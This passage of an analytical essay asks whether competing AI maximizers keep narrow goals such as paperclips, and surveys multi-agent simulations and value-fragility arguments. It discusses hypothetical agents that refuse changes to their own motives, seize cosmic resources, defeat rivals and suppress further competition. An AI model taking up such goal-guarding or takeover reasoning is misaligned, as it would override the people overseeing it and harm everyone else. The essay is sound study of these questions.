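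The strength of the selection also depends on how many generations the expansion takes. If seeds travel 10 light-years at a time, crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short journeys with a plan to launch probes over very long distances, which takes few generations and uses limited resources, so evolution would have little effect. However, that plan isn't designed for maximum speed, so competition might push the colonists towards a different one.

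### Can a narrow goal survive?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but denies that such a narrow goal would be likely to last among agents that compete and improve themselves. A paperclip maximizer must keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, even though nothing in a basic description of matter corresponds to bent wire. It must also refuse changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake face neither constraint, so the author expects them to win.

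The author compares this to the development of human motives. People evolved urges to explore the next valley and gain status, and these urges grew into astronomy, category theory and expeditions to Antarctica. On this view, a goal becomes broader as its holder becomes more capable. But humans are weak evidence about maximizers. Humans never evolved a precise utility function to protect, while a maximizer has a strong reason to protect its own, since a successor that wants something else will make fewer paperclips.

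The costs may also be too small to matter. If keeping track of what counts as a paperclip took a billionth of an agent's earnings, then at a 10% return the agent would fall behind by only about one part in 20 million over 500 periods. The task might also get no harder as the agent grows, in which case its cost would keep shrinking as a share of earnings. Selection can eliminate the goal only if the cost rises along with the agent's resources.

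It isn't clear that valuing intelligence for its own sake would help an agent either. Such an agent would spend resources on intelligence beyond the point where it speeds up growth, and would fall behind for the same reason as an agent that makes paperclips. A reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt. That is a reason for an agent to be intelligent, but a paperclip maximizer can be intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

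The author thinks the strongest objection is that a single agent with a narrow goal might defeat everyone else before selection had time to act, and then prevent further competition. The author answers that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. This shows that a sole ruler would have to stay intelligent, but not that it would give up a narrow goal such as making paperclips.

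Evidence could eventually settle some of this. The author would count it against the argument if increasingly capable AI models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat agents that optimized for intelligence.

### Growing first and spending later

A paperclip maximizer that doesn't care when its paperclips exist can reinvest everything, grow at the full 10%, and turn its resources into paperclips at the end. After 500 periods, it can make about 134 times as many as the agent that spent a tenth of its earnings on paperclips all along, even counting the ones that agent made on the way. Selection for growth would eliminate agents that want paperclips now. For example, an agent that valued next period's paperclips 15% less than this period's would spend its resources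 immediately and soon own almost nothing. But until the growth is over, a patient maximizer behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about growth, so selection can't favor either one.

Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) discusses this idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that an agent can copy its competitors' methods of gaining resources and differ from them only in how it uses those resources afterwards. Varied goals would then be able to survive even very intense competition, and each agent's eventual share of resources would depend mostly on its starting share.

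Carrying a goal must not slow the agent down much. A probe already needs designs for factories and maps of billions of stars, so a description of what to build at the end would add very little to its memory. Even a small delay can matter a lot, though, because the faster side can surround the slower one. Suppose two agents start 10 light-years apart and spread in every direction at constant speeds, and their probes can fly past stars that the other holds. If one is 1% slower, it will reach stars first only inside a sphere about 1,000 light-years across. If it is slower by one part in a million, the sphere is 10 million light-years across. At one part in a trillion, the sphere would be far larger than the region anyone can ever reach, so the two agents would divide that region almost equally.

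The expansion also has to end. In a universe with unlimited territory, even a delay of one part in a trillion would eventually leave the slower agent with a vanishing share, and a maximizer that waited for the growth to stop would never make a paperclip. In the real universe, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so a patient agent has a definite time to stop expanding. Before then, it can start turning a star system into paperclips once the system is too far behind the frontier to affect the race.

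Patience can still fail if growth destroys the resources the agent was saving. Carlsmith describes "locusts", agents that want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would both rather keep their galaxies, so both could gain by agreeing to grow more slowly. Neither can make that agreement with a locust, which has no other use for the galaxy. If the paperclip maximizer has to burn 90% of each galaxy to keep up, its goal survives but it can make only a tenth as many paperclips, and if it has to burn everything, it can make none.

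Burning should decrease as the universe fills up, because there are fewer places left to race to. A patient agent has no reason to burn the last galaxy it reaches. The outermost fifth of a sphere's radius contains about half its volume, so if patient agents stopped burning after four-fifths of the journey, about half the territory would still be ahead of them. Locusts would still burn their own share, but patient agents would have resources left to use.

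Goals must also survive copying. If each generation of probes has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its goal, 99.9% of the probes will still have it after a thousand generations, but practically none will after a billion. Machines can reduce the risk much further than animals can. For example, a probe could carry three copies of its goal and follow the majority wherever they differ. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least two were wrong there would be about three in a trillion.

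Majority votes protect the text of a goal, but a successor with a new design might interpret the same text differently. An agent that checked its successors for this could grow more slowly than one that didn't care what its successors wanted and skipped the checks. Carlsmith lists this as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. If an agent spent a tenth of its earnings on checks, it would fall behind as fast as the agent that spent a tenth on paperclips.

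*Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, describes how a goal could disappear while agents were still acting on it. In its example, a society of paperclip-making machines has no central authority. One machine puts slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips, and another saves metal by making smaller paperclips. Their descendants take over, until paperclip production is a leftover habit or stops altogether. Patient machines would avoid this pressure because they wouldn't make paperclips during the race. But a patient machine that lost its goal by accident would behave just like the others, and nobody would notice until it was time to spend resources on paperclips.

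Arun thinks a central authority could keep the machines working together like the cells of a body. Some would still go rogue, as cancer cells do, and an ecosystem of rogue machines might persist wherever removing them took more resources than tolerating them. Unity therefore makes a goal easier to preserve, but a sufficiently large maximizer might always contain some agents with other goals.

Finally, the patient agent has to keep what it has gained. If defence has a large enough advantage, spending about 1% of a galaxy's resources on defence deters attackers who want a profit, but locusts may not care about profit. Carlsmith worries that they would invade even if they had to build enormous arsenals, because they like building them, and that no treaty could get them to stop. He thinks the best futures would probably require preventing such agents from gaining power, though he is frightened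 by how much control this might take.

If these conditions hold, endless competition needn't change what agents want. It would only determine how long they had to wait for it. If the conditions fail, the likely survivors are agents that value growth itself or don't care what their successors value. There may also be more than one stable outcome, since each agent's best strategy depends on what the others do. People still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

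### Why a paperclip maximizer might need many minds

The prediction of variety starts with the fact that paperclips can't notice an approaching rival, repair damage or respond to a natural disaster. A competent maximizer knows that it doesn't understand everything about the universe, so it will expect dangers it can't yet describe. Fixed instructions may not be enough against those dangers, and it will need intelligence that can learn and change plans.

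One central mind couldn't guard a large territory, because news of a danger and the orders to deal with it would take too long to travel. A maximizer that had to react within two years would need a capable mind within one light-year of every place it wanted to protect. Some financial firms face the same problem on a much smaller scale, and pay to put their computers in the same building as a stock exchange so that they can react to prices a fraction of a second sooner.

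These minds would have reasons to differ. One might have to deal with radiation near the centre of a galaxy, and another with a rival across the border. Each could store everything the others had learned, but it would use fewer resources if it made routine decisions with methods suited to local conditions. A group of specialists would tend to outcompete a group of identical generalists. The minds would also receive different information at different times and have to act before they could share it, so they could diverge as identical twins can when they grow up apart. A single maximizer could therefore become a large population of distinct individuals, all working to make more paperclips.

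Arun adds that the maximizer might deliberately keep agents with different software, to test rival approaches and preserve the best. Making paperclips on a cosmic scale would require mining, space travel and much science, and such creative work might also depend on play and art. Competition among the agents could lead to lasting partnerships and communities. Arun notes that evolution produced friendship and music from a task as barren as copying DNA.

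Carlsmith suggests that competition may also preserve variety because there may be no single best competitor. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then whenever one becomes common, the one that beats it can spread, so all three may persist. Even a world of locusts might be an ever-changing ecosystem instead of a uniform mass of replicators. This is compatible with Hanson's claim about preferences, since agents can all want to grow but do it in very different ways.

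The argument shows much more about intelligence than about inner life. The guards might plan and learn without being conscious or enjoying anything. Carlsmith leaves open whether every mind that can model itself and reflect on its own states is conscious. If so, a world of competing maximizers would contain a great deal of consciousness. If consciousness instead depends on some special feature of brains, competition might remove it as a waste of resources.

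Conscious guards could also be miserable. Constant fear might make a mind better at watching for attackers, and a paperclip maximizer would accept torment that led to more paperclips. Evolution produced pain as well as music, so it gives little reassurance. The maximizer would choose whatever design worked best, so how its guards felt would depend on engineering facts that nobody yet knows.

Differences between the guards would not give them different goals either. A million specialists could disagree about how to protect a mine while agreeing that everything beyond the needs of defence should become paperclips. If the guards did develop goals of their own, the maximizer would see this as a failure. Any independent mind might rebel, so a maximizer that feared losing control would have a reason to use fewer minds, make them as alike as possible and limit what they could learn. How much variety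 it allowed would depend on whether it feared surprises from outside more than its own guards.

### What happens when the threats recede

The need for distributed minds falls quickly as the time available to respond increases. Suppose a maximizer owns a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years, and a mind has to receive news of any danger and send help within a fixed time. The table gives the rough number of minds needed, which is the territory's volume divided by the volume one mind can protect.

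| Time available | Farthest a mind can be | Minds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 light-year | 1 billion |
| 20 years | 10 light-years | 1 million |
| 200 years | 100 light-years | 1,000 |
| 2,000 years | 1,000 light-years | 1 |

Ten times as much warning reduces the minimum number of minds a thousandfold. The maximizer might keep more than the minimum as insurance, but each extra mind uses matter and energy that could have gone into paperclips. Specialization would also become less useful, because the maximizer could wait for the best general solution and send it everywhere.

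Even an effective defence might take up only a small part of the territory. If 1% of a galaxy is enough for defence, the other 99% can become paperclips. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the defenders would still have the resources of a billion stars, which could support an enormous and varied society.

The two ways in which competition might spare something from uniformity are in tension. A patient maximizer can keep its goal and finally act on it if expansion ends and its territory is safe from theft, but those conditions remove most of its reasons to maintain a large population of different minds. If the threats continue, it needs those minds, but it also has to spend more on defence and has less left for paperclips. Minds would probably be most varied during the struggle, and a secure peace would bring back the uniform patches that dividing resources produces.

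Even then, the maximizer would need some intelligence, because machinery wears out, stars explode, and it could never be certain that it had thought of every danger. Galaxies that had moved out of one another's reach would still need guarding against rebellion from within. But a paperclip maximizer values a guard only for the paperclips it expects the guard to save, so it would dismantle any guard whose metal could make more.

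## What simulated populations of competing agents do

The forecasts so far come from reasoning about agents that nobody has built. Researchers have built much simpler agents and let populations of them compete for apples, territory or computer memory. These simulations cover narrower questions than the one about paperclips. A result's relevance to maximizers depends on what the simulated agents maximize, whether their goals differ and what they compete for.

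### Why ecologists expect a single winner

According to a long-standing rule in biology, the competitive exclusion principle, two species that compete for the same limited resource can't both persist at constant numbers.

Suppose that self-copying paperclip factories and staple factories draw metal from one well-mixed pool, which refills at a steady rate. Paperclip factories need 2 tonnes of metal per cubic kilometre to replace the ones that wear out, and staple factories need 3. Above 3 tonnes, both kinds multiply and drain the pool. Below 3, the staple factories dwindle, but the paperclip factories keep multiplying until the level reaches 2, where no staple factory can survive. Ecologists call the resource level at which a species just holds steady its R*, and the species with the lowest R* excludes the others. A crowded pool therefore favours the factories that can survive on the least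 metal, unlike the earlier race for unclaimed stars, which favoured the fastest growers.

More species can coexist when there are more resources. At equilibrium, every species must have a growth rate of zero, so S species give S equations in M unknowns, which are the levels of the M resources that limit growth. If S is larger than M, the equations have a common solution only by coincidence, so no more species can persist than there are limiting resources. For example, two kinds of plankton can live together if nitrogen limits one and phosphorus limits the other.

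A paperclip factory and a staple factory compete even though their goals differ, because both need metal. If they drew on one well-mixed pool of metal, one product would disappear. Both could survive if each factory had metal that the other couldn't reach, because the two supplies would then be separate resources, even if they were chemically identical. A universe can therefore support as many agents as it has regions that an agent can keep others out of.

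Rock-paper-scissors cycles, of the kind Carlsmith suggested, can also let species coexist. Let a, b and c be the population shares of three types, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the simplest model, A's share grows at a rate of b − c, B's at c − a and C's at a − b. These rates add to zero, so the product abc never changes and the three types rise and fall in turn forever. But real populations are finite, and if any individual can meet any other, chance eventually eliminates one type, and one of the remaining two then eliminates the other. For example, if A dies out first, B wipes out C.

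Space can prevent this. If each type meets only its neighbours, A advances into B's territory while C advances into A's, and the borders keep moving without any type taking everything. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008) found rotating spirals in simulations of this kind. Maximizers would not like the resulting patchwork, because every place keeps changing hands. If one filled a region with paperclips, the next owner would soon use them as scrap.

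### Learning to guard apples

Ecological models usually fix how each species behaves, whereas in reinforcement learning a program tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring it more reward. Researchers can therefore observe whether programs learn to share, fight or keep away. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used this method in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* to study twelve programs that shared a simulated orchard. Each program learned separately and was rewarded only for the apples it picked.

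Apples grew back faster where more remained. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby had a 10% chance of regrowing one at each step, a spot with one or two had a 1% chance, and a spot with none stayed bare until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. Agents could also fire a beam that removed whoever it hit from the game for 25 steps. An agent got no direct reward for a hit, but it left more apples for the agents still in the game.

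At first the agents wandered at random and the orchard stayed healthy. After about 900 games, they had become so good at picking apples that they stripped it bare, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. Then they learned to shoot one another, which removed competitors and left fewer agents picking at any moment. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Forty hits in a game prevented as much picking as one agent would do in the whole game.

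Territories appeared when one side had an advantage, although the behavior described above looks like endless conflict. In one version, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the orchard and drive the others out. It harvested its territory sustainably and collected more apples than they did, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the orchard.

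Walls had a similar effect when all the agents had beams. If each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage faded if the regions were equally fertile but lasted if one region was richer. With more entrances or no walls, no agent kept a lead. Easier defence therefore led to lasting ownership, as the argument about galaxies predicts, but it also favoured the agent that learned to defend first.

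Perolat and colleagues also estimated what an agent would gain by using its beam. Late in training, every agent did better by using it, whatever the others did, but the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use their beams. Such a group would gain from a treaty in which some agents disarmed and were compensated, but these agents had no way to propose one. In a similar game, human players often divided the resource into territories.

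### Populations that keep apart

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a larger world than the orchard, modelled on online role-playing games and holding up to 128 agents at once instead of twelve. They compared one, two, four and eight populations of up to 16 agents each. The members of each population shared one neural network, which learned separately from those of other populations. Every agent received one point for each step it stayed alive.

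The agents needed food and water. A forest square gave 5 units of food and was then empty, with a 2.5% chance of recovering at each step, so recovery took 40 steps on average. Since an agent used one unit of food per step, it needed about eight such squares to itself. Agents could also kill one another and steal supplies. The strongest attack killed a healthy agent in one blow, so whoever struck first won, and the agents learned to keep their distance.

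Larger groups explored more of the map because crowding made it worthwhile to look elsewhere. As the number of populations rose, each tended to settle in a different region. A single population typically followed one long route into the map, while eight populations followed many shorter ones. Agents could do better by avoiding places where others were eating, so the populations didn't have to negotiate borders.

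Agents separated most clearly on a fixed map where meeting others was unprofitable. When they could also gain from combat, the separation was less consistent. This fits the bargaining argument, in which agents have more reason to keep apart when they lose more by fighting, but it provides little evidence about agents that could profit from a decisive attack.

Later versions of the game gave agents more ways to interact. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a contest in which 128 agents in 16 teams could barter as well as fight. Agents with different goods can both gain by bartering, but swapping goods is much easier than dividing a universe, because each side can receive its goods at once, while a border agreement requires promises about what both sides will do later.

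Populations can also divide up kinds of work rather than land. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues spread 960 individuals over 60 simulated islands. When a species earned more on an island, more of its members went there in later rounds. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human populations grow this way when incomes rise.

In one game, the agents ate two kinds of shrub that slowed each other's growth. An agent earned more for each successive shrub of the same kind, up to 250 points, but switching kinds reduced its reward to 1. Agents that specialized in different shrubs also helped each other, because eating one kind made room for the other to grow. Leibo and colleagues compared a single species of 960 agents with four species of 240 agents each, with a separate neural network for each species. The four species earned more in total and per agent. A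 single species could also learn to divide the work, but its one network had to contain both specialities and select which to use.

The advantage persisted when one shrub was much more valuable than the other. Specialists in the less valuable shrub earned less than specialists in the more valuable one, but both did better together than either would have alone. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer might both profit if the waste from one factory were raw material for the other. Without such a benefit, diversity gives a maximizer no reason to leave a competitor in business.

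None of these three experiments could have ended with a single survivor. In the orchard, agents came back 25 steps after a hit. In the role-playing world, new agents from every population kept arriving to replace the dead. On the islands, the total size of each species was fixed, and the rule for moving between islands kept a few members of a species even on islands where it did badly. The experiments show how agents arrange themselves when none can be permanently eliminated, but not whether a weak agent would survive if it could be.

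### Programs that fight for a computer

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write small programs called warriors and load them into a simulated computer that doesn't distinguish instructions from data. A warrior can therefore overwrite another's code and make it crash, and the last one running wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and alter warriors. In each round, they kept the changes that worked best against the winners of earlier rounds.

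A Core War battle among N warriors awards N points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The total is always N as long as somebody survives, so fighting doesn't reduce it and there is no bargaining range. This makes Core War a poor test of whether maximizers would share the universe, though it is still a good way to study what relentless competition does to their methods.

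Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs from different warriors and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-made ones not used in the runs. With more rounds, the evolved warriors beat or tied more of these opponents. They also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes separately.

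The convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and if the fitted trend continued, the number of rounds needed for complete convergence would grow exponentially. The experiment supports the idea that rivals will come to fight in similar ways. But every warrior had the same goal from the start, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether competition would change a paperclip maximizer's goal.

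Training each new warrior against up to ten predecessors, instead of only the latest one, also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors trios among the warriors by 77%. Carlsmith's suggestion that cycles could preserve variety may therefore depend on competitors forgetting old opponents, which capable maximizers would have little reason to do. But the earlier warriors in this experiment never changed, and rivals that could look for new ways to beat their successors might keep the cycle going.

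Variety did help during the search. The program that bred the warriors kept the best warrior of each of many fighting styles, including styles that were currently losing. When the researchers made all the warriors compete for a single place instead, the results were significantly worse. This is direct but small-scale evidence for Arun's claim that a maximizer would benefit from keeping agents with different software. The maximizer would still need only as much variety as improved its search.

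In another experiment, the language model produced a specialist warrior for each of 294 human opponents. For 96.3% of those opponents, at least one warrior in the collection could win or tie, but the average warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them. A collection of specialists is useful only if its owner knows which one to send. A maximizer facing an unfamiliar attacker far from home might therefore do better with a generalist.

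### Neural networks in a petri dish

Another recent paper, *Petri Dish NCA* by Zhang, Risi and Darlow, comes closer to agents with conflicting goals. It introduces a simulation in which several small neural networks compete for squares on a grid. The simulation builds on neural cellular automata, in which a network updates each square based on the squares next to it. In this version, every network keeps learning while it competes.

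Each network optimizes the logarithm of the total territory it occupies, which rises as the territory grows. The networks all follow this rule, but each counts only its own squares, much as a paperclip maximizer counts only paperclips and a staple maximizer only staples. When networks meet, the simulation compares each one's attack pattern with the other's defence pattern and gives the stronger network more influence over the square. A network needs more than 40% of the influence to stay there, so at most two can share a square.

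These contests don't reliably produce lasting territories. Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Many Worlds* that the simulation is sensitive to its settings. A world often freezes, turns into noise or ends with one network in every square. In their tests, the original version with its default settings produced noise, while randomly chosen settings produced some regular cycles.

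To get richer behaviour, Berdica and colleagues ran 30 worlds in parallel and scored each by how much it differed from earlier worlds and from the other current ones. At regular intervals, they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter or so with altered copies of high scorers. Over 500 rounds, this produced spirals, moving clusters that sent out colonies, and large shapes with stable borders and active interiors.

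In worlds with seven networks, several were present at every measurement. The average mixture had an entropy of about 2.3 bits, where higher entropy means the networks shared the grid more evenly. Five networks with equal shares would have about the same entropy, and seven would have 2.8 bits.

Much of this coexistence came from the outside selection. The search favoured unusual worlds, so a world that one network had completely filled would score poorly once the search had found enough others like it. Competing maximizers have no outside process that starts the world over when one of them wins. The experiment shows that local competition can sustain many agents under suitable conditions, but it took a search that favoured variety to find those conditions.

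The evidence also comes from a very small family of simulations. In *Digital Ecosystems*, Sakana AI's later interactive version of the petri dish, Darlow reports knowing of no other system that had trained several competing species this way. This version lets users change the rules while the networks adapt, which could help show which conditions coexistence depends on.

Another simulation is a reason not to trust a single striking run. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) let up to 10,000 cells, each with its own neural network, compete on a grid. They trained each of six combinations of network design and learning method three times for 50,000 generations, then set the trained networks against one another. In six-way contests, the winner changed between training runs and between settings.

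The arena's rules also encouraged clusters directly. A young cell with fewer than two relatives beside it became hungry about eleven times as fast as one with two or more. Any patches these cells form are therefore not evidence that independent agents would choose to divide territory. Ge and Cheng accordingly avoid naming an overall winner, and their preprint has not gone through peer review.

### Language models in a world of scarce energy

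Language models can act in a simulation without learning everything from scratch. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) used them in a version of Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents gather an unevenly distributed resource. The agents could reproduce, share energy or attack, and the simulation capped their number at 60.

Over 1,000 steps, the agents gathered around two patches rich in energy and formed separate populations. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini then had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, and they mostly stayed where they were. Agents running on GPT-4o also had enough energy but kept exploring.

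The first group behaved as if it had a bounded goal. A linear maximizer would have looked for more energy or for a way around the population limit. Both models are well behind current ones, and a different model or task description might have led to other behaviour. The result mainly shows that agents with the same world and resources can differ in how much they seem to seek.

### What the simulated agents lack

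The table shows what each agent gains from, whether it can lose permanently within a contest, and what pattern resulted.

| Simulation | What an agent gains from | Can it lose for good? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | apples it picks | no | conflict; territories where exclusion is easy |
| Role-playing world | time it stays alive | its population can't | populations spread into different regions |
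| Shrub islands | shrubs it eats | its species can't | specialists that help one another |
| Core War | outlasting others | yes | similar behaviour, varied code |
| Petri dish | squares it occupies | yes | noise, one winner or a changing mixture |

The conflicts of interest here are in one way more realistic than they look, because although all the agents in the orchard have the same kind of reward, each values only its own apples. Two true paperclip maximizers would not have this conflict, because each would value the other's paperclips as much as its own. When competing for resources, two selfish apple pickers are more like a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer.

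These simulations are much less useful for predicting what the universe would contain, because many agents can share a resource and all make the same thing from it. To test whether different goals survive competition, a simulation would need agents that turn the same material into different products and can drive one another out permanently. Researchers could then measure how much of each product was left, as well as how many agents survived.

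The agents also can't make binding deals. They can't inspect one another's programs, build a common successor, or hold a lottery whose result the loser must accept. A simulated war therefore doesn't show that maximizers would reject a treaty. Simulated territories show that agents sometimes keep apart without an agreement, but not that maximizers could enforce one.

Finally, these learners are weak maximizers. In another game in the Malthusian experiments, young clams could settle at once for a small reward or swim to a richer place more than ten steps away. Programs that trained alone kept settling at once, even when they received a bonus for curiosity. Programs that trained among crowds discovered the richer places because competitors had made the starting area worse. An agent that planned well wouldn't need competition to find them. It might also see opportunities for conquest or compromise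 that none of these learners could find.

### Would the agents really have different goals?

The paperclip and staple example assumes that the agents want different things. Future AIs might instead be similar to each other, because developers train them on similar data by similar methods. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, models are asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fall into two groups.

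In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They examined the answers in several ways, including by labelling what each one compared time to, and no method supported the claim of two groups. They also object to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the standard of comparison. Two answers about time will usually be more alike than an answer about time and one about soup, whoever writes them.

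Schaeffer and colleagues found some remaining similarity and leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied, so at least part of the measured similarity depends on how people ask rather than on a fixed limit to what the models can produce.

Even a strong similarity between answers would be weak evidence of similar goals. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer might write the same helpful metaphor if both expected it to keep their users happy. Two models with nearly identical habits could also have slightly different goals, and according to the value fragility argument, a slight difference can matter enormously once an agent optimizes hard enough. A useful test would need to compare what the models pursue when they have many options and much to gain, which is harder than comparing their metaphors.

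If the agents did turn out alike, the effect would depend on whether their shared goal was impartial. If a thousand AIs all wanted paperclips and didn't care who made them, they would only need to divide the work. But if each wanted computers for its own use, they would have strong reasons to compete, even though their goals were of the same kind. They might reach a deal more easily than strangers would, because identical programs can recognize each other and cooperate. The universe would then be divided among a thousand owners, with much the same machinery in every region.

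## What a patchwork of foreign goals is worth

Even if the agents do have different goals and each keeps its own part of the universe, the evaluative question remains. An outsider who shares none of their goals might find the patchwork worthless, and the argument for that verdict has four premises:

1. None of the agents has her values.
2. Each agent optimizes its own part intensely.
3. A part that an agent optimizes intensely for other values is worth almost nothing to her.
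4. Parts that are worth almost nothing add up to almost nothing.

We are assuming that none of the agents has her values. Each of the other claims could be false, but to assess them we need a definition of "almost nothing". In MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use gambles to measure how much a future is worth. Extinction counts as 0, and the best future humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well counts as 1. If someone thinks a future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of that best future and a 99% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.01 by her values.

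### Goals with something missing

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* is the usual source for the claim that a foreign optimizer's territory is worth almost nothing. Its example is a mind that lacks only boredom. In ordinary life such a mind might be hard to tell from a person, since nobody has the power to replay one afternoon forever, but a mind that controlled a galaxy would have that power. Yudkowsky thought the absence of consciousness could be just as ruinous.

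He thought more than one of these omissions would be fatal, but not every one. Elsewhere he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of the most important human qualities, and suggested that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just a few such qualities. If so, an agent's values could differ from the outsider's in many details without ruining its territory for her, as long as they included the few things that matter most.

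Moorhouse and MacAskill model how one omission can greatly reduce a future's value. They treat that value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. With five independent factors and every score equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03. Three in four futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. They compare a future with one very low score to a person whose life is going well in every respect except that she has severe depression. She is one problem away from an excellent life, but her actual well-being may be closer to the average.

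Value may not work like this. If it were instead the average of the factors, the future with the six scores above would be worth 0.78, and its one low score would be a minor flaw. The model doesn't change the value of paperclips, which score zero on every factor, but it explains how agents whose goals resemble the outsider's could be nearly as bad for her as a paperclip maximizer.

### How close is close enough?

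A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that a goal close to one's own on every possible outcome does little harm, however hard an agent pursues it. Let u be the outsider's utility function and v the agent's, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose they never differ by more than 1 point. The outsider's favourite outcome has a v at most 1 point below its u. The agent picks the outcome with the highest v, so its choice has a v at least that high and a u at most 1 point below its v. The outsider therefore loses at most 2 points. She would lose no more than that to a patchwork of a thousand agents if all their goals were this close to hers.

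On this account, trouble comes from goals that agree with hers in familiar cases but fail badly elsewhere, as the goal without boredom does. We can't tell from the phrase "slightly different" whether two goals differ in this way.

How much an outsider loses when an agent with different goals controls a region depends on how their goals differ. Suppose the region has one unit of resources to divide between happiness, h, and freedom, f, and the outsider values the region at h × f. The best split is half and half, which is worth 0.25. An agent that cares somewhat more about happiness might maximize h^0.6 f^0.4 instead. It would put 0.6 into happiness and 0.4 into freedom, so the region would be worth 0.24 to her, or 96% of the best. An agent that ignored freedom would put nothing into it, so the region would be worth zero to her. But if she valued the region at h + f, she would lose nothing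 even under that agent, because every split would be worth 1.

Formal work supports the view that omissions are especially dangerous. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled human value as a set of attributes and found conditions under which every goal that leaves out one attribute is catastrophic. The paper also mentions Neth's suggestion to study goals that are simpler than human values but still respond to every attribute. The agent with the 60–40 balance also responds to everything the outsider values, which is why it does her so little harm.

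An optimizer whose goal omits nothing obvious may still use its resources in ways worth far less than the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, for someone with a linear goal, a few uses of matter and energy are probably worth far more than almost all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which is weak evidence for a claim about how to use galaxies. They also argue that a civilization could use its resources in an astronomical number of ways, most of which they think would be worth essentially nothing.

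They also describe a disagreement much narrower than the one between people and paperclip maximizers. Some people think well-being consists only of good experiences, while others think knowledge, friendship and beauty count too. Today both groups would recommend much the same things, such as money, education and health care. With advanced technology, the first group could fill a galaxy with machines in permanent bliss, and the second might regard almost all of that galaxy as wasted.

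### Goals that ask only for an absence

Some people mainly want the universe to be free of certain things, above all suffering. To them, a galaxy of paperclips, staples or bare rock is close to the best possible result, so value fragility doesn't apply. Carlsmith notes this exception but says it holds only if most of the ways agents might steer the universe don't produce the unwanted thing. Paperclips don't suffer, but the minds that guard them might, if fear or pain made them better guards.

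The number of agents can matter a great deal to someone who wants no part of the universe to contain vast suffering. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance of wanting something that involves such suffering. With a sole ruler, there is a 1% chance that suffering fills the universe. With 100 agents that hold equal parts, there is a 63% chance that at least one part contains it, although on average it still fills 1% of the universe. Someone who minds suffering in proportion to its amount has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but someone who thinks that suffering throughout even one galaxy ruins everything would much prefer a sole ruler.

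### Adding up the parts

If every part is worth exactly zero and worth adds up, the whole is worth zero too. But if each part is worth slightly more than zero, the total can be large because there are so many parts. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that people could ever affect at 20 billion. If each galaxy in the patchwork is worth a millionth of what it could have been worth to the outsider, the whole is worth a millionth of the best possible universe, or as much as 20,000 galaxies used perfectly. This loses nearly all the possible value, but what remains is immense compared with anything that has happened on Earth. Someone with a bounded goal might get nearly everything she wanted.

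One part of the patchwork may also make up for what another lacks. In the earlier model, the value of a future is the product of five factors. Five agents could divide the universe equally, with each agent's part scoring 0 on a different factor and 1 on the other four. If the outsider multiplies the scores within each part, every part is worth zero. But if she averages each factor over the whole universe before multiplying, every factor scores 0.8, and the patchwork is worth 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

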